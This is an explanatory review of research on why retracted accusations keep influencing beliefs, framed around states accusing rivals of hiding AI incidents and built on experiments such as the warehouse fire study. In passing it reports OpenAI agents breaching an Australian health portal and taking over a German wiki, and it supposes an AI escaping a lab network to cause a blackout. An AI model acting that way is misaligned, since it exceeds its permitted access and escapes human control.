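# The continued influence of retracted accusations about hidden disasters

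## Retracted accusations and the ways their damage is measured

A retracted accusation is one that the accuser has publicly taken back. Governments and newspapers sometimes blame a state, a company or a group for causing or hiding a disaster, then find evidence that they were wrong. For example, a state might accuse a rival of hiding an accident with an AI system and later admit its mistake. Whether the accusation still has effects after the correction is a question of some practical importance now that the United States and China are developing a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, as EconoTimes reports in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

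Since the late 1980s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people go on using a claim in later judgments after a clear retraction. They call this the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes a typical test. Participants read a news story about a waterworks that shuts down because of dead fish in the water. They learn that a company dumped toxic chemicals there, and later that no evidence incriminates the company and that it complied with all standards. Many readers still tend to agree afterwards that the company did it and should take responsibility. Researchers call the source of the first claim the informant and the source that withdraws it the retractor. One body can be both, as when a ministry corrects itself.

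An attribution is a statement of who or what caused an event. A concealed AI incident is a dangerous event involving an AI system that the responsible state or company hides from others. Anyone who alleges one therefore claims both that an event involving an AI system happened and that somebody knew about it and hid it. A correction can retract either claim without retracting the other.

Concealment is the harder of the two to establish, because from outside it looks much like slowness. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Knew of Medicare Breach When Altman Met Australian Minister* (2026), OpenAI knew that an AI agent had breached an Australian government health statistics portal before its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the country's defence minister. Officials heard about the breach nine days later. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had conceded that it needed standards for when and how to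 share such incidents. The News International's *OpenAI admits it needs new rules for rogue AI incidents* (2026) recounts that this concession followed reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, months before a bigger breach became public. Nine days is late, but whether it amounts to hiding depends on what the company intended and what it owed to whom. An accuser who alleges a cover-up and later concedes that the other side was only slow has made a retraction, but much of the audience may hear it as a confirmation.

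A retraction is a public statement that an earlier claim was wrong or unsupported, and a denial by the accused does not count as one. *Moscow’s secrecy about suspected plague case follows a pattern from Soviet era* (Associated Press, 2026) reports one such denial. In October 2026, after a Russian laboratory worker died following severe pneumonia, Russia's public health watchdog told the World Health Organization that the Irkutsk region had registered no case of plague. A denial like this is weak evidence on its own, since an innocent state and a guilty one would both make it.

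### Withdrawn, disproved, dropped or disputed

People easily confuse several things that can happen to an accusation. The accuser may withdraw it. Other people may disprove it while the accuser stands by it or keeps silent. The accuser may quietly drop it, so that officials stop repeating it but nobody announces that it was wrong. The dispute may also remain unresolved, as it was for the Irkutsk death in early October, when IBTimes UK's *Test Tube Accident or Buryatia Trip?* (2026) set out conflicting accounts, one pointing to a laboratory accident and the other to a work trip.

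Measurements of the damage are unreliable if they confuse retracted accusations with ones still in dispute. The scare over a childhood vaccine and autism is an example. A British study suggested the link in 1998, and the UK Department of Health immediately pointed to the lack of evidence. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) reports that in 2002, between 20% and 25% of the public still believed in the link, and a further 39% to 53% thought the evidence was equal on both sides. The journal did not retract the article until years later, so the survey measured opinion in a dispute that one party had not given up, rather than the continued influence effect.

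Strictly speaking, the effect requires a clear withdrawal. Without one, researchers have no date from which to measure it, and a person who still believes a disputed claim may not be mistaken. Accusations that are simply dropped are the hardest to study, because there is no withdrawal date or text, and people who heard the original charge have no particular reason to change their minds.

### Four measures of damage

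Take two invented countries, Arden and Belmar. A border region of Arden loses power for two days. Arden's foreign minister announces that an AI system got out of a Belmar laboratory's test network and brought down the grid, and that Belmar covered it up. Arden bars Belmar's AI firms from public contracts. Six weeks later the minister publishes a correction: a faulty transformer caused the blackout, and no AI system had any part in it. An investigator who wanted to know how much harm was left could look at:

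- Belief in the claim. Do people in Arden still think a Belmar system caused the blackout?
- Inferences drawn from it. Would Belmar own up to a real accident? Why did the head of its grid agency resign that spring?
- Attitude to the accused. How warmly do people in Arden feel towards Belmar, compared with before?
- Conduct. Does the contract ban stand, has trade recovered, do the two governments still exchange safety data?

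These measures can diverge. A shopkeeper in Arden may fully accept the correction and still dislike Belmar more than she did in the winter. The government may drop the claim but keep the ban, because lifting it takes a vote that no member of parliament wants to propose. Or a trade deal may end the ban while a third of the public still believes in the runaway system.

The experiments support this, at least for the first three measures. *Does truth matter to voters?* summarises a study in which Ecker and colleagues gave readers a fictitious report of a liquor-store robbery. In the report, the police first suspected Aboriginal Australians and later said they no longer did. Most readers remembered the correction when asked about it directly. But when asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the attackers, some answered that the attackers spoke an Aboriginal language, a detail that was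 not in the report. A survey question about belief alone would not have detected this effect.

Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, propose a reason. They had 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, gave half of them a correction, and asked about the fraud and about the character and habits of the person accused. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults, tried several formats of correction. In both, belief in the fraud was easier to reverse than the beliefs about the person that readers had built on it. The correction addressed only the fraud, not the person's character. The same would happen in Arden. A faulty transformer clears Belmar of the blackout, but it does not show that Belmar is candid about its accidents. Someone who now thinks of Belmar as secretive has lost the evidence for that view but has seen no evidence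 against it.

Belief echo is the usual term for a negative attitude that remains after a person has given up the false belief behind it. Thorson (2016) introduced the term in *Belief Echoes* after finding the pattern in three experiments on negative political information. The pattern appeared even when the correction came immediately.

People can believe a claim less and still feel colder towards the group it concerns. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, asked Japanese adults to check online whether Korean residents make up more than 20% of the people on welfare. (The true figure is about 1.7%.) In a control group that looked up something unrelated, 37.9% believed the claim, compared with 25.6% of those who searched for it. But the searchers also felt colder towards South Koreans, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second study with 2,189 people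 found the same pattern, with smaller drops in warmth. These results show that attitudes cannot be inferred from a fall in belief. They do not show that retractions cause dislike, because the experiments involved no retractions and the searchers came across a good deal of hostile material. In her dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter* (2026), van Huijstee concludes that research that measures only the accuracy of beliefs has probably overestimated how well corrections work.

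Behavior is harder to measure in a laboratory, so researchers use substitutes for it. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, had participants rate fictional politicians and choose between pairs of them in a mock election. Politicians whom a second post had cleared of misconduct received lower ratings and fewer votes than politicians whom nobody had accused, and both differences remained two days later.

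Lewandowsky and colleagues describe a case from outside the laboratory, that of Listerine mouthwash. Its makers had advertised it for more than 50 years as a help against colds and sore throats. The US Federal Trade Commission then forced the company to withdraw the claim in television spots that ran for 16 months from 1978 and cost $10 million. Belief in the claim fell, but 57% of Listerine users still gave its supposed medicinal effects as a key factor in buying it, compared with 15% of users of a competing product. Although the claim praised a product instead of accusing anyone, the case matters for Belmar because a purchase, like a sanction, can continue after the reason for it has been officially withdrawn.

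### The three-group experiment

The Listerine figures cannot show how many people would have bought mouthwash for their colds if the company had never made the claim. Experimenters get such a baseline by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first never sees the accusation, the second sees it without a retraction, and the third sees it and then reads the retraction. All three groups then answer the same questions.

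*Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used this design with a fictitious man called John and about 100 people per group. Participants read 27 statements about John's behaviour, most of them dull. In one experiment he was accused of kicking his dog hard in the head. Participants then rated his likability from 1 to 7.

| Comparison | What it shows | Gap in likability |
|---|---|---|
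| Never accused against accused | The harm the accusation does if it stands | 1.51 |
| Accused against accused and cleared | The harm the retraction repairs | 1.21 |
| Never accused against accused and cleared | The harm left over, which is the continued influence effect | 0.31 |

Dividing the last gap by the first gives the share of the damage that survives, which is 0.31 / 1.51, or about a fifth. This share is meaningful only if the first gap is real, because otherwise the accusation did no damage for a retraction to repair.

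All three groups matter. Without the people who were never told of the accusation, the retraction in John's case would look like a plain success, because it raised his rating by more than a point. Researchers also need the people who saw the accusation but no retraction, since otherwise they could tell that some damage remained but not whether the retraction had helped. Some studies use only two groups; *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes a design that compares only corrected readers with those who were never told. Across the wider literature, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, find that a correction typically reduces reliance on a claim, but often not to the level of people who never heard it.

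The damage left after a retraction is usually the smallest of the three gaps, and so the easiest to miss. Mickelberg and colleagues tested an accusation that John had an affair with his best friend's wife. It lowered his rating by 0.74 points when it stood and by 0.15 when it was retracted. About a fifth of the damage again remained, but with 100 people per group, a gap of 0.15 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a third experiment, about a neighbour's chestnut tree, John's rating recovered completely. Pooling all three experiments gives a remaining loss of 0.13 points, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of 0.35 to a gain of 0.09. The researchers also tested whether the remaining effects in the affair and tree experiments were small enough to ignore, and could not show that they were. A null result from a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that an accused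 party's reputation has recovered.

A simpler alternative is to follow the same people through time. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 876 people gave their opinion on an issue three times: before a false claim (an average of 4.08), after it (4.82) and after its retraction (4.62). The retraction reversed only 0.20 of the 0.74 shift, a little over a quarter, compared with four fifths for John in the dog experiment. The topics and questions differ too much to average the two results. The before-and-after design also has no control group, so it cannot rule out that some of the change comes from asking people the same question repeatedly.

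Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, included a group who read a story about a warehouse fire and saw the false claim only in its correction. These readers mentioned the claim about as often as readers who had seen both the claim and the correction. So when Arden's minister clears Belmar on the evening news, some viewers will be hearing about the runaway AI system for the first time, and the accusation may influence a few of them despite the correction.

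### Which cases history keeps

Historians cannot assign real states to experimental groups. They have one accusation, one correction and the events that followed, usually between countries that already distrusted each other. If relations are poor a year after the correction, they may have been just as poor a year before the accusation. Without a measure of relations from before the accusation, historians may blame it for damage caused by the older rivalry.

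The choice of cases is a worse problem. People remember a false accusation because it did damage, such as leading to a war, ruining a trade or deciding an election. A charge that a ministry corrected within days, with no harm done, gets a paragraph in an old newspaper. Suppose there were 100 retracted false accusations, of which ten did lasting harm, and historians wrote up eight of those ten and four of the other ninety. Anyone reading the literature would find lasting harm in eight of twelve cases and conclude that retracted accusations do lasting harm two times out of three, when the true rate is one in ten. These numbers are made up and no one knows the real ones, but it is clear enough that famous cases overstate the harm in the typical case, perhaps by a lot.

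Cases that became famous for their total damage can still show which kind of damage came first, whether the sanction continued after people stopped believing the accusation, and what finally ended it. Fame distorts these details less than it distorts the total. But averaging a handful of famous cases cannot show how long the damage typically lasts.

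## Why a withdrawn cause keeps being used in the warehouse fire experiments

Much of what psychologists know about retracted claims comes from experiments that use one invented story about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow wrote it for memory experiments published in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert, at the University of Michigan, adapted it in the early 1990s. Other researchers have reused it ever since, on paper, on screens and as a series of tweets. The story has an advantage over famous historical cases because readers have no prior opinions about the fire. Whatever they think about it comes from the text or their own inferences.

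### Thirteen messages about a fire

Each reader gets a booklet with one short message per page and may not turn back. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, print the messages in full. Condensed, the version with the retraction goes like this:

1. 25 January, 8:58 p.m. An alarm call comes from a stationery wholesaler's warehouse, which has offices, a display room and a storage hall.
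2. A serious fire in the storage hall is already out of control. A fire engine leaves at 9:00.
3. The night guard raised the alarm after he smelled smoke.
4. 4:00 a.m. The fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet off the storage hall started the fire.
5. 4:30 a.m. Police Investigator Lucas says there are reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders.
6. Firefighters describe thick, oily smoke, sheets of flame and intense heat.
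7. Several explosions endangered the firefighters, but nobody died.
8. Two firefighters have gone to hospital after breathing toxic fumes.
9. Six months earlier, workers put out a small fire on the same premises.
10. 10:00 a.m. The owner puts the damage at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The building was insured.
11. 10:40 a.m. Lucas sends a second message: the closet was actually empty before the fire.
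12. The shipping supervisor lists what the hall contained: paper, envelopes, school supplies and photocopiers.
13. 11:30 a.m. The fire is out and the hall is gutted.

The control group's story differs in two places. In message 5 Lucas reports that the closet was empty, and in message 11 he reports only that the two firefighters have left hospital.

The claim in message 5 comes just before the facts it explains. Paint accounts for the oily smoke and the fumes, gas cylinders account for the explosions, and a closet full of both makes the owner look careless. Message 11 retracts the claim and removes these explanations, leaving readers with a short circuit in an empty closet, in a building full of paper and scissors, and no reason for the explosions.

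After reading, participants write down what they remember, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task and then fill in a questionnaire. Ten questions are about facts from the messages. Ten more are about things the messages never stated, such as what could have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense, and why an insurer might refuse the claim. The last two are about whether participants noticed any correction.

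A coder who does not know which version a participant read then counts the answers that fit the withdrawn cause. An answer fits if it mentions paint, gas or the closet (without adding that the closet was empty), or if it blames carelessness. "The owner was negligent" counts, even if the participant never mentions paint. The coder separately counts direct mentions of the paint and gas, including those in the free recall.

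### Early retractions and idle details

One natural explanation is that readers discard a retracted claim but not the conclusions they drew from it. By message 11, for example, a reader has probably concluded that the cylinders exploded, and she may keep that conclusion even after she stops believing there were any cylinders. If so, the withdrawn cause should influence readers less when it is retracted immediately, before they have concluded much from it.

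Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested this on 64 students. Some read the retraction on the page right after the claim, some read it near the end of the booklet, and a control group never read the claim. Students with the early retraction gave an average of 4.0 answers that fitted paint and gas, those with the late retraction gave 3.5, and the control group gave 1.3. The difference between the early and late groups was not significant. Everyone in the late group recalled the retraction, as did 91% of the early group, and the pattern was the same when the few who did not recall it were excluded.

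So at least some of the reasoning from paint and gas probably happens after the retraction. Readers in the early group already knew that the closet was empty when they read about the explosions, but they still used the cylinders to explain them, either while reading or later when answering the questionnaire. For people who had already read the claim, an early correction worked no better than a late one, though the late one came after only a few minutes, and a government might take weeks. A fast correction can still limit how many people hear a claim.

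People reuse a withdrawn detail when it explains something, and mostly don't when it is incidental. Johnson and Seifert tested whether the paint comes up only because it is fresh in memory. They gave some of the 61 students in their next study a version in which the closet was empty from the start and the manager of a shop across the street raised the alarm. The shop sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Of these readers, 80% could later say what the shop sold, but they gave only 1.13 answers on average that fitted paint and gas. Readers of the closet story gave 3.88 if the claim stood and 3.40 if Lucas withdrew it.

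When the researchers asked these students directly what caused the fire, only 13% named the paint and gas. Most of the others gave a cause such as faulty wiring or arson, or left the question blank. Yet nearly two thirds of the students mentioned the paint and gas somewhere without adding that the report was wrong. Their stated beliefs again differed from their inferences, even though the sample included people who had never read a retraction. A reader can believe that faulty wiring started the fire and still use the gas cylinders to explain why it got so bad.

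### What a new cause does

In a second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert gave some readers a replacement cause. After the retraction, these readers saw one more message, which said that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags near the paper bales and several suspicious empty steel drums, and that the owner denied knowing anything about them. The table gives the average number of answers per person that fitted each cause, and the number of direct mentions of paint and gas.

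| What the group read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about the closet, never withdrawn | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Claim, then a bare retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Claim, then a retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only, closet always empty | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone had no measurable effect. When signs of arson were added, answers based on paint and gas fell most of the way to the level of readers who had never heard of them, and readers explained the fire by arson instead. But they still remembered the paint and gas, and mentioned them directly about as often as the others who had read the claim.

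Each group had only about 20 people, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, and the complete failure of the bare retraction looks like an extreme result. When Connor Desai and Reimers showed the fire story as tweets to 365 Americans for their 2022 paper, readers who saw a retraction referred to the withdrawn cause less often than readers who saw none. The arson clue is also a strong alternative because it explains the oily smoke, the explosions and the insurer's refusal to pay. A replacement that explained only half of this would presumably help less.

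People also keep using a withdrawn cause when the story is more alarming. The Association for Psychological Science's *Piecing Together the Flight 370 Narrative* describes three experiments that Ecker, Lewandowsky and Apai published in 2011. Participants read news reports about a fictitious plane crash, which was first blamed on either terrorists or bad weather. A later report withdrew that cause, and some versions added that investigators had traced the crash to a faulty fuel tank. Withdrawing the cause alone did not reliably get people to drop it. The retraction worked better when it included the fuel tank explanation.

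People kept relying on the retracted claim just as much when the cause was terrorism as when it was the weather, although the terrorism version did affect how they said they felt. This is mildly surprising, since people tend to remember emotional events better than neutral ones. Because terrorism has a culprit and weather does not, the result also gives some reason to doubt that people hold on to a claim more merely because it blames somebody. However, the experiments dealt with the moderate feelings that a news report about strangers produces, and they do not cover a public that believes a rival state has just attacked it.

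Explaining why a claim was wrong does not seem to work as well as giving a new cause, because the explanation does not tell readers what exploded. Connor Desai and Reimers told some readers that the claim about the closet had been an honest error and others that it had been a lie. Neither explanation reduced the number of references to paint and gas any more than a plain retraction did. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, also found no benefit.

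In the Arden and Belmar example, the correction offers a replacement cause, the faulty transformer, which accounts well for the blackout. But an accusation of concealment explains more than the event. Suppose that Belmar's officials did not answer Arden's calls for three days, and that the public took this as a sign they had something to hide. The transformer doesn't explain that silence. The warehouse experiments suggest that people would most likely keep using the withdrawn claim to explain it, so a correction would need to give a separate explanation for the silence.

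### Updating or retrieval

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people keep using a withdrawn cause. One, the updating account, starts from the situation model, a person's mental picture of an event and its causes, built from reports and the person's own inferences. It holds that readers of a retraction do not fully revise this picture, because removing the gas cylinders would leave the explosions unexplained, and people are more comfortable with a partly wrong picture than an incomplete one.

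On the retrieval account, people store both the claim and the retraction in memory, and the error arises during recall. A question about explosions automatically brings gas cylinders to mind, but remembering that Lucas retracted the claim about them takes deliberate effort, which people do not always make.

Either account can explain the warehouse results. The retrieval account is consistent with nearly everyone in those experiments remembering the retraction, because they remembered it when asked about corrections, and that question is itself a reminder. The question about explosions gave them no such reminder. On both accounts, a new cause should help, since it fills the gap in a person's understanding of the fire and gives them something else to recall. The accounts are also compatible, since both faults could occur in the same person.

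A failure of updating would happen while people read the retraction, whereas a failure of retrieval would happen while they answer the questions. Brain imaging should be able to show which occurs, but Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, describe two scanning studies that point in opposite directions. In the first, brain regions that help to combine information responded differently to retractions than to other statements during reading, but showed no such difference when people answered questions. A follow-up study did not find the difference during reading and pointed to retrieval instead.

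Sanderson and colleagues used doorways in a behavioural test. People find it harder to recall what they learned in one room after walking into another. If readers have to fit a retraction into their existing picture of events as they read it, changing rooms between the claim and the retraction should make this harder, and they should rely on the claim more.

In the first experiment, 112 students read a report, such as one about an emergency landing first blamed on the weather. Half of them stayed in one room. The other half read the first part in one room and the retraction in another. One room was dimly lit, scented and hung with landscape posters, and the other was plain white. Changing rooms made no difference to how much students relied on the retracted claim. In a second experiment the rooms were virtual, and people who changed rooms relied on the claim less, the reverse of what the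 updating account predicts. The new room may have made the retraction more distinct in memory and easier to find later, which would favour the retrieval account. The evidence for this is weak, because the first experiment found no effect and the second result was unexpected.

Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading short news stories and found signs of extra effort where the text corrected the cause. Slower reading was tentatively associated with less reliance on the withdrawn cause, but only when the correction did not repeat the original claim. The updating account requires this effort, but the effort does not show that updating fails. Wong and colleagues also note that earlier studies have produced mixed results on whether people with more working memory, who should find it easier to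 combine the original claim and its correction, are less prone to the continued influence effect.

### Looking at the reader's picture of the event

Nobody had measured the situation model directly in one of these experiments until recently, when Hey and colleagues did so with 435 people in Britain, using the story of the waterworks and the dead fish. They stopped participants twice, once after the claim that a company had dumped chemicals and once after the retraction. Each time they asked nine questions about how participants understood the situation, such as how risky the water was to drink or what legal consequences might follow. People could answer without mentioning the company. Trained raters, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored how much each open answer relied on the claim. After the questions, participants did sums and read *The Great Gatsby* until 45 minutes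 had passed, then rated statements about the company's guilt.

The retraction lowered agreement with the claim on all nine questions, so people did update, but only partly. The more of the claim that remained in a person's picture of events after the retraction, the more that person later held it against the company. The correlation was 0.57, so this picture accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the final judgments.

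The more decisive part of the design was when participants learned how trustworthy each speaker was. Some learned this before reading the speakers' statements, when it could still shape how they understood the event. Others learned it only after reading, but long before the final ratings. If the continued influence effect came purely from retrieval, this knowledge should have affected both groups' ratings, because both groups had it by then. It affected only the group that had it while reading. A pure retrieval account can't easily explain this result unless the second group had forgotten what they learned about the speakers, which Hey and colleagues consider unlikely but cannot rule out.

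The results do not fit the updating account perfectly either. Among people who knew about the speakers in advance, the picture they had formed before the retraction still predicted their final judgment, even after accounting for the picture they had formed after it, and did so about as strongly as the later picture. They had apparently kept the first picture alongside the corrected one and drew on both. This did not happen in the other group, and nobody yet knows why.

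The researchers randomly assigned what people knew about the speakers but could only measure the pictures people formed. Some of the correlation may therefore come from participants who distrust drug companies in general, since they would score high on both the nine questions and the final ratings. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a good part of the damage happens while people take in the retraction. If so, a correction has to work when people first hear it, because they will have already settled on a picture by the time a reminder a month later tells them the claim was false.

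### Using a claim while knowing that it is wrong

Both accounts treat the effect as a failure of memory, but a person who remembers reading that the closet was empty might still mention the cylinders on purpose. That would be a sensible answer to a questionnaire about what *could* have caused the explosions, since the cylinders are the only explosive items in the story.

*To be continued*, a preprint on six experiments with 1,446 participants, presents evidence that people frequently rely on withdrawn information even when they recognise it as misleading. Participants who knowingly used the information relied on it more overall than the others did. They said they used it because it was relevant and explained things. Neither advance warnings nor changes in the credibility of the sources removed the pattern. After debriefing, reliance dropped most among those who had identified the information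 as misleading, so they were not firmly attached to it.

According to the preprint, people trade mental effort against uncertainty. An account of the fire that includes the gas cylinders is settled and takes little effort to keep in mind, whereas removing them leaves many possible causes to weigh. On this view, it is reasonable to keep using the cylinders as the explanation, at least until the facts make that difficult.

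People's reports about their own reasons are not always reliable, and some of these participants may have been trying to give a full answer to a question about a text. This is a concern for all the warehouse experiments, because counting answers cannot show whether someone was misled or only being thorough. The reason people keep using a withdrawn claim also affects how to correct them. Repeating the retraction would help people who have forgotten it, but those who remember it and use the claim for want of anything better need another explanation of the event.

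### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, appear to give very different estimates of the size of the effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies and found an effect of r = -.05, which looks close to zero. The minus sign means that people were still slightly misled after a correction. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, put the persistence of misinformation after a correction at d = 0.75 to 1.06, which is large by the standards of psychology.

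Part of the contrast is only a matter of units. The statistic r is a correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, while d is the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations, the usual yardstick for how much individuals vary. For two groups of equal size, and ignoring the sign, the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so an r of .05 is a d of about 0.10. That still leaves one estimate seven to ten times as large as the other. To get a feel for the difference, pick one person at random who heard a claim and its retraction, and another who never heard the claim. If d is 0.10 and the scores follow the usual bell curve, the first person will be the one who leans more towards the claim in about 53% of such pairs, hardly better than a coin toss. With Chan and colleagues' figures it is 70% to 77%.

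Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the kind of study included in each average. In the experiments that Chan and colleagues pooled, the false claim had a very large effect before it was corrected, with d between 2.41 and 3.08. Effects that large are typical of invented stories, where readers know only what the text tells them. Few people write about gas cylinders in a stationery warehouse unless a message has mentioned them. On a real controversy, people already hold widely varying opinions, and one false message shifts them only a little. Because the initial effect is small, a small effect after the retraction does not show that the retraction worked well.

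The share of the damage that survives a correction is more informative than either average. Dividing Chan and colleagues' persistence figures by the effect of the uncorrected claim gives about a third, somewhat more than the fifth that remained in the experiment about John and his dog. An r of -.05 is not enough to calculate this share without also knowing how much harm the claims did at the start.

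Averages can also hide disagreement between studies. If half of a set of studies had r = -.30, and the other half had r = .20 because their corrections left people better informed than if they had never heard the claim, the mean would also be -.05, even though no study had a result close to that.

An accusation about a rival's laboratory resembles both kinds of study. Hardly anyone in Arden knows what goes on inside Belmar's laboratories, so on the facts of the case the public is like the warehouse readers, and the larger estimate is probably the better guide. But most people decided long ago whether Belmar is the sort of country that hides things, so a single accusation or its retraction would change that opinion less.

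Even within one experiment, how much of a retracted claim's influence survives depends on what the researchers count. In Johnson and Seifert's table, among students who read the retraction together with signs of arson, 23% of the claim's influence survived in their answers to the inference questions (0.50 of 2.22), but 93% survived in their direct mentions of paint and gas (2.96 of 3.18). A meta-analyst choosing one of these numbers could therefore report the retraction as either a success or an almost total failure. The inference answers are the better choice for most purposes, since a direct mention may show only that a student remembers the text.

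The form of the question may matter too. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the original warehouse experiment online with 44 French speakers. Instead of answering open questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. People who had read the claim and its retraction gave 36% of their points to the paint-and-gas answers, compared with 26% among people who had never read the claim. The effect size (d) was 0.69, less than half the 1.52 in Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiment, but with so few participants the true value could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

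## How trust in the accuser and the corrector changes the result

In the warehouse story, Investigator Lucas both reports the paint and gas cylinders and retracts the report, and readers have no particular reason to doubt him either time. People seldom trust governments that much. When Arden's minister clears Belmar, some viewers will wonder what Belmar offered in return, and a viewer who suspects a deal has a reason to keep believing the accusation even if her memory is perfect.

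In a 2010 study, the psychologists Guillory and Geraci asked participants why they thought someone had issued a retraction. *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) reports that most participants thought it corrected a mistake, but a substantial number suspected a cover-up, and those people relied more on the original claim. People who were already convinced of the claim may have suspected a cover-up for that reason, so the result does not prove that the suspicion came first. To test whether suspicion makes people rely more on the claim, experimenters have to control who issues the retraction.

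### Trustworthiness and expertise

Psychologists divide a source's credibility into trustworthiness, which is its willingness to tell the truth, and expertise, which is its knowledge of the truth. A source can have one without the other. A state's grid engineers, for example, may know exactly what caused a blackout but have orders to lie about it.

In 2013 Guillory and Geraci separately varied the trustworthiness and expertise of the people retracting a story about a politician seen taking a bribe. Retractions from trustworthy people reduced reliance on the story more than retractions from untrustworthy ones, but expertise made no difference. The experts included the politician himself and his campaign manager, and the non-experts included his rival's wife. Ecker and Antonio object that these people differed in how close they were to the events rather than in expertise as usually understood,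 and that they all had a stake in the outcome.

Ecker and Antonio therefore ran a cleaner test. They first had 80 people rate possible speakers, such as a biologist at the water department or an employee of a mine. Then 53 Australian students read several short news stories, including one in which officials blamed a mining company's pollution for killing fish in a river. Near the end, a person whose name and job were given said the company was not responsible. The students later answered questions about each story, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10 for how much the students relied on the withdrawn claim.

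| Who retracted the claim | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.31 |
| Untrustworthy non-expert | 5.04 |
| Untrustworthy expert | 5.19 |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 4.37 |
| Trustworthy expert | 4.33 |

A correction from an untrustworthy expert barely lowered the score. A trustworthy layman's correction lowered it as much as a trustworthy expert's, but only by about one point. The experiment had no group that never read the claim, so the scores do not show how much of the claim's influence remained.

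A second experiment, with 68 students, included such a group. All the speakers were experts, and the students rated the credibility of every message as they read it. Those who never saw the claim scored 3.13, and those who saw it without a retraction scored 4.93. Students scored 5.24 after a retraction from a trustworthy expert and 5.88 after one from an untrustworthy expert, so neither retraction helped. Ecker and Antonio conclude that the effect of trustworthiness did not replicate. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because the gap between the two kinds of speaker was 0.64 points, close to the 0.77 of the first experiment, although with this sample it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The failure of both retractions is more surprising. The researchers suspect that rating every message made the students wary in general, and that the retractions suffered most because they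 were brief and offered no supporting arguments.

Readers may also overlook who is speaking. *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment based on Ecker and Antonio's method. Some participants first went through inoculation, which warns people of attempts to mislead them and supplies counterarguments in advance. These participants relied less on the claim when the correction came from a source high in both trustworthiness and expertise. The source's reliability made no difference to ordinary participants. Buczel and colleagues had expected inoculation to make people pay closer attention to sources. If it did, a trusted corrector helps mainly when the audience notices who it is.

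### The accuser's credibility works in the opposite direction

Most of these studies varied only the corrector. In the experiment about the waterworks and the dead fish, Hey and colleagues varied the credibility of the informant and the corrector together. Each was either a journalist or a blogger, and a 30-word description gave an example of the person's past accurate or misleading reporting.

When participants read the descriptions before the statements, a credible informant made them hold more against the company 45 minutes later, and a credible retractor made them hold less against it. Using the journalist instead of the blogger as informant raised the final score by about 0.7 standard deviations, and using the journalist as retractor lowered it by a little over 0.6. The two effects were nearly equal, and the informant's credibility did not change how much the retractor's mattered. An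 accusation made by one journalist and withdrawn by another should therefore do about as much lasting harm as one made by a blogger and withdrawn by another blogger. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) reports this pattern in two earlier experiments by the same researchers.

The meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky partly conflicts with these findings. As Ecker and Antonio summarise it, the credibility of the original source strongly affected how much influence remained, but the credibility of the retracting source had no significant effect. However, most early experiments used fairly credible correctors, who may have varied too little for an average across studies to show an effect. An experiment that randomly assigns credible and dubious correctors is a better test.

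In the Arden example, the same ministry makes the accusation and withdraws it six weeks later. Trust in the ministry makes people more likely to believe both the accusation, which hurts Belmar, and the retraction, which helps it. If the pattern from the waterworks experiment held here, the two effects would roughly cancel. It might not hold, because the informant and the retractor in that experiment were different people. A ministry that retracts its own charge admits a serious error, and some of its audience will trust it less when it issues the retraction.

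However, the speakers' credibility made no measurable difference to participants who learned about it only after reading. They had accepted the informant's claim about as fully as those who knew him to be a reliable journalist. People apparently trust an unknown source by default and do not revise that trust later. If Arden's newspapers quote an unnamed security official on the runaway AI system, and readers learn a month later that the official has a record of false alarms, it may be too late to change their beliefs much. A well-known minister is different because people already have an opinion of her when she speaks.

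### Explaining how the error arose

An accuser might try to make its correction more believable by explaining how it got the facts wrong. Connor Desai and Reimers found no clear benefit from this in their warehouse tests. Readers who learned of an honest error made 0.89 times as many references to paint and gas as readers of a plain correction, but the margin of error runs from 0.56 to 1.32, so the explanation could have moderately helped or moderately hurt.

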